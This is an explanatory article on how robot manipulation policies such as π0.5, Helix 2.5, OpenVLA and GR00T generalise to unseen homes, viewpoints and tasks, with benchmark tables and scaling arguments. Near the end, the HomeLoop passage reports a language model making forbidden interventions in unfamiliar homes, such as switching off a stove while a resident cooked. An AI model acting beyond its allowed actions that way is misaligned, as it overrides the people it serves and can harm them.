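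The most relevant training data was about 400 hours of the same kinds of robot doing chores in about 100 homes. It supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed arms in a wider range of homes, many types of robot in laboratories, subtask labels written by people, and captioned pictures and questions from the web. The second stage concentrated on household data and added step-by-step instructions from people coaching the robot. This stage used only successful recordings below a certain length, which probably removed some of the recoveries that protect a cloned policy from covariate shift.

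### The test in new homes

Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes and in mock kitchens and bedrooms where they could repeat the same trial with different models. The robot had been trained on all the chores elsewhere, but the rooms and objects were new. It normally got ten attempts at each chore and earned points for the steps it completed in each attempt.

| Chore | Points available | What earns them |
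|---|---|---|
| Dishes in the sink | 8 | Picking up each of four items, and placing each in the sink |
| Item in a drawer | 4 | Picking it up, opening the drawer, putting it in, closing the drawer |
| Laundry in a basket | 3 | Picking it up, getting it into or onto the basket, getting it fully inside |
| Making the bed | 5 | Covering the sheets, placing two pillows, and doing both neatly |

The score is a percentage of these points, so a robot that always leaves the drawer open still gets 75% on that chore. Black and colleagues report that the robot consistently succeeded with the dishes, the drawer and the laundry in all three real homes. They also report that its scores in the mock rooms were representative of its scores in real ones.

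In a narrower test in unseen kitchens, the robot had to move one named object out of five. The target was further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time. *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own summary of the work, reports numerical results, including for models trained without some of the data.

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: chose correctly | Familiar: put in the right place | Unfamiliar kinds: chose correctly | Unfamiliar: put in the right place |
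|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Unfamiliar objects only had to go into a drawer, while the scores for familiar objects average a drawer task and a sink task. The higher scores on unfamiliar objects therefore don't mean that they were easier to handle.

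Removing the fixed arms' data from training lowered success with unfamiliar objects by 63 percentage points. Removing web data lowered it by 20, although Physical Intelligence writes that web data made the biggest difference for these objects. The fixed arms are lighter than the wheeled robots, so the company could take them to more homes.

### Training in the test home itself

To find out how much the number of homes matters, Black and colleagues trained models on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct examples for each model, so that the variety of locations changed but the amount of data didn't. Scores on the four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

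The model trained on 104 other locations did about as well as one that also received demonstrations from the test homes. This suggests most of the first model's remaining mistakes had little to do with the home being new. The mistakes Black and colleagues describe mostly fit this explanation. The robot's arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Both could happen in a familiar home. The exception is unfamiliar drawer handles, which also caused persistent trouble.

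With only about 40 trials per model, the comparison could miss a moderate difference. If scores vary between trials with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of ten points.

A model trained only on data from the test homes, without the data from other robots, the labels or the web pictures, did significantly worse than the full model, which was trained without any data from those homes. A model trained only on mobile-robot data from the 104 locations also did significantly worse than the full model.

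### More homes or more demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separates the number of environments from the number of demonstrations in each. It finds that performance in new places follows roughly a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once each environment has enough demonstrations, adding more improves performance very little. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

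Under a power law, each doubling of the number of homes removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Suppose a robot fails 40% of the time after training in 8 homes, and each doubling removes 30% of its failures. It would fail 28% of the time with 16 homes, 20% with 32 and 14% with 64. To get below 10%, it would need 128 homes, 16 times the original number.

A simple average shows why extra demonstrations in the same home soon stop helping. Suppose we want to estimate the typical height of a drawer handle by measuring n drawers in each of H homes. If the variance between homes is B and the variance within a home is W, the variance of the estimate is

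B/H + W/(Hn).

With B = W = 1, measuring ten drawers in each of ten homes gives a variance of 0.11. Measuring a hundred drawers in each of those homes only reduces it to 0.10. Measuring one drawer in each of a hundred homes reduces it to 0.02, with the same number of measurements as in the first case. A policy is much more complicated than an average, but a hundredth demonstration in the same kitchen still adds little information about other kitchens.

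Varying the training homes should also make false cues less reliable, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Training sets have kept growing, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings. If the power law holds at this scale, the benefit in new homes will depend heavily on how many different places those recordings cover.

### Newer robots

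The robotics company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and ran its humanoid robot there without any new training, its chief executive announced (Adcock, 2026). The robot had to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese press report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026).

Figure's scoring was stricter than Physical Intelligence's. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, explains that a trial got no credit unless the robot finished the whole chore, which for tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial also failed if a person intervened even once for safety. As with π0.5, the robot had learned these chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new.

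Without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, the same model succeeded only 9% of the time. Figure also compared the new model, Helix 2.5, with its predecessor, which had needed data from the site where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the older model's success rate at a single site with half as much task data. Because the two models differ in other ways, this comparison is weaker evidence of what demonstrations in the test home would add than Physical Intelligence's comparison.

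*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) trains a humanoid robot in 1,000 computer-generated homes instead of real ones, using 300 hours of episodes that required no human involvement. The robot walked to a target, sat down, opened doors, crouched, crawled and pushed objects. Its success rate averaged 91% both in 100 new simulated environments and in six real ones.

It did worse when combining these skills. In simulation, its success rates for crouching, walking to a target and pushing were 95%, 98% and 93%, which multiply to 87%, but it completed all three in a row only 64% of the time. One skill may leave the robot in a position from which it has rarely practised the next, although the combined tests also used a different number of environments. In ten real-world trials, all in one environment, it completed the sequence five times.

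Physical Intelligence has also tried changing the robot's body. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) reports that the model folded T-shirts on a robot that had never trained on laundry, and did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts at controlling that robot. The model also followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen.

π0.7 learns from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. People label each recording with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and the training data also includes the recording's length. When the robot is working, an engineer can request fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes. For an unfamiliar appliance such as an air fryer, a person can talk the robot through the task one step at a time. The engineers can then train the model on those instructions so that it can do the task alone.

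### Moving the camera

A new home changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes them separately in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. According to *See What Matters* (2026), *LIBERO-Plus* moves and turns the camera, starts the arm with its joints at random angles, and uses a language model to rewrite the instructions. It also changes the lighting, the background and the positions of objects, and adds noise to the images.

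The table gives success rates for two versions of the open model OpenVLA and for MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
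| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

OpenVLA rarely succeeded when anything about the setup changed. OpenVLA-OFT handled new lighting and backgrounds well but failed about two-thirds of the time from a new starting pose. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern across several benchmarks, with policies usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to starting positions than to lighting and background.

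One likely reason is that engineers can imitate new lighting by editing the recorded pictures. Black and colleagues randomly vary the brightness, contrast and colour of their pictures, crop them slightly and rotate them by up to five degrees. None of these edits can show a cup from the other side of the table. A new starting pose is even harder to imitate, because the robot needs different movements from the ones in the recordings.

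MCF-Proto is meant to reduce this problem by describing movements relative to what the robot's camera shows instead of in fixed room coordinates. Reaching forward for a cup can then have much the same description from different starting poses. This may explain why MCF-Proto's largest gains were on camera position and starting pose, but it still failed about a third of the time on both.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another altered version of the benchmark, concludes that scores above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect rote memorisation. The failures with a moved camera or arm fit that conclusion, but it seems too strong for changes in lighting and background, where OpenVLA-OFT stayed close to or above 90%.

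The problem persists in later models. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model under each change at three levels of severity.

| What changed | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Camera shake | 66% | 64% | 31.5% |
| Noise in the gripper's measured position | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61% | 56% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 61.5% | 62% | 61% |
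| Brightness | 62% | 66.5% | 61% |
| Extra objects | 72% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

Success changed little when the brightness or the wording changed, but fell steeply when the camera moved or the gripper's position reading became unreliable. Oddly, success rose when objects were added, which suggests that they did not make these tasks harder for the model. The two benchmarks differ, so the tables can't show whether GR00T N1.7 is more robust than MCF-Proto.

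### A new home and a new kind of task

Training a robot in many homes rather than one weakens the assumption of a shared environment. The next home only has to come from the same population as the training homes, instead of matching a single training home in every way that matters. If a company picked enough training homes at random from that population, the robot's average performance in new homes should be close to its average in the training homes.

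This average guarantees nothing about any particular home, and companies don't choose homes at random. All of Figure's test homes, for example, were in one region. A home with ordinary drawers in an unusual arrangement probably lies within the range of the training data, but a home with a kind of drawer handle absent from the training homes may lie outside it, which would explain π0.5's trouble with handles.

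Web data let π0.5 recognise objects that were absent from its robot recordings, such as a funnel or safety goggles. But a robot can recognise an object without having learned what to do with it, and placing one of these in a drawer uses a movement π0.5 had already learned.

New kinds of tasks are much harder. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trains policies on 300 simulated household tasks and tests them on 50, including 16 multi-step tasks absent from training. On those 16, π0.5 succeeded 1.2% of the time and GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of Nvidia's model, 4.4%. π0.5 averaged 16.9% over all 50 tasks, which implies about 24% on the 34 it had trained on if every task counts equally. That rate is also modest, but it is about twenty times π0.5's rate on the unseen tasks.

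*CheckVLA* (2026), also tested on the *RoboCasa365* benchmark, pairs the policy with a verifier, which monitors execution using a learned model of what the robot's actions will do. The verifier trains on both failures and successes, and neither it nor the policy trains on the test kitchens. The system averaged 36.1%, more than twice π0.5's score. But another system, Qwen-RobotManip, reached 35.9%, and the systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verifier contributed.

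New objects can cause errors even when the task is familiar. *APT* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 demonstrations per task, then tested it on picking up objects that did not appear in the demonstrations. In cluttered scenes, π0.5 often picked up the wrong object when two had similar colours, for example a grape instead of an aubergine. *APT*'s own model, which has extra pretraining for the part that produces movements, made few such errors.

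Three real homes may also be too few for a reliable test. *HomeLoop* (2026) suggests this, though it tests a language model directing a robot and household devices in simulation, not a policy trained by imitation. The language model passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed 9 of them in at least one of ten other homes. It never made a forbidden intervention in the main house, but it did in 15 episodes in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where it faced one task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. A scripted program completed all of these tasks, so the homes did not make them impossible.

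An engineer who needs a robot to work in one known place can still collect demonstrations there. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that trains the company's models on data customers upload, adapting them to new tasks, environments or robots. A customer who records the data at the robot's workplace restores the shared environment that the older guarantees assume, but this takes an expert's time at every new site.
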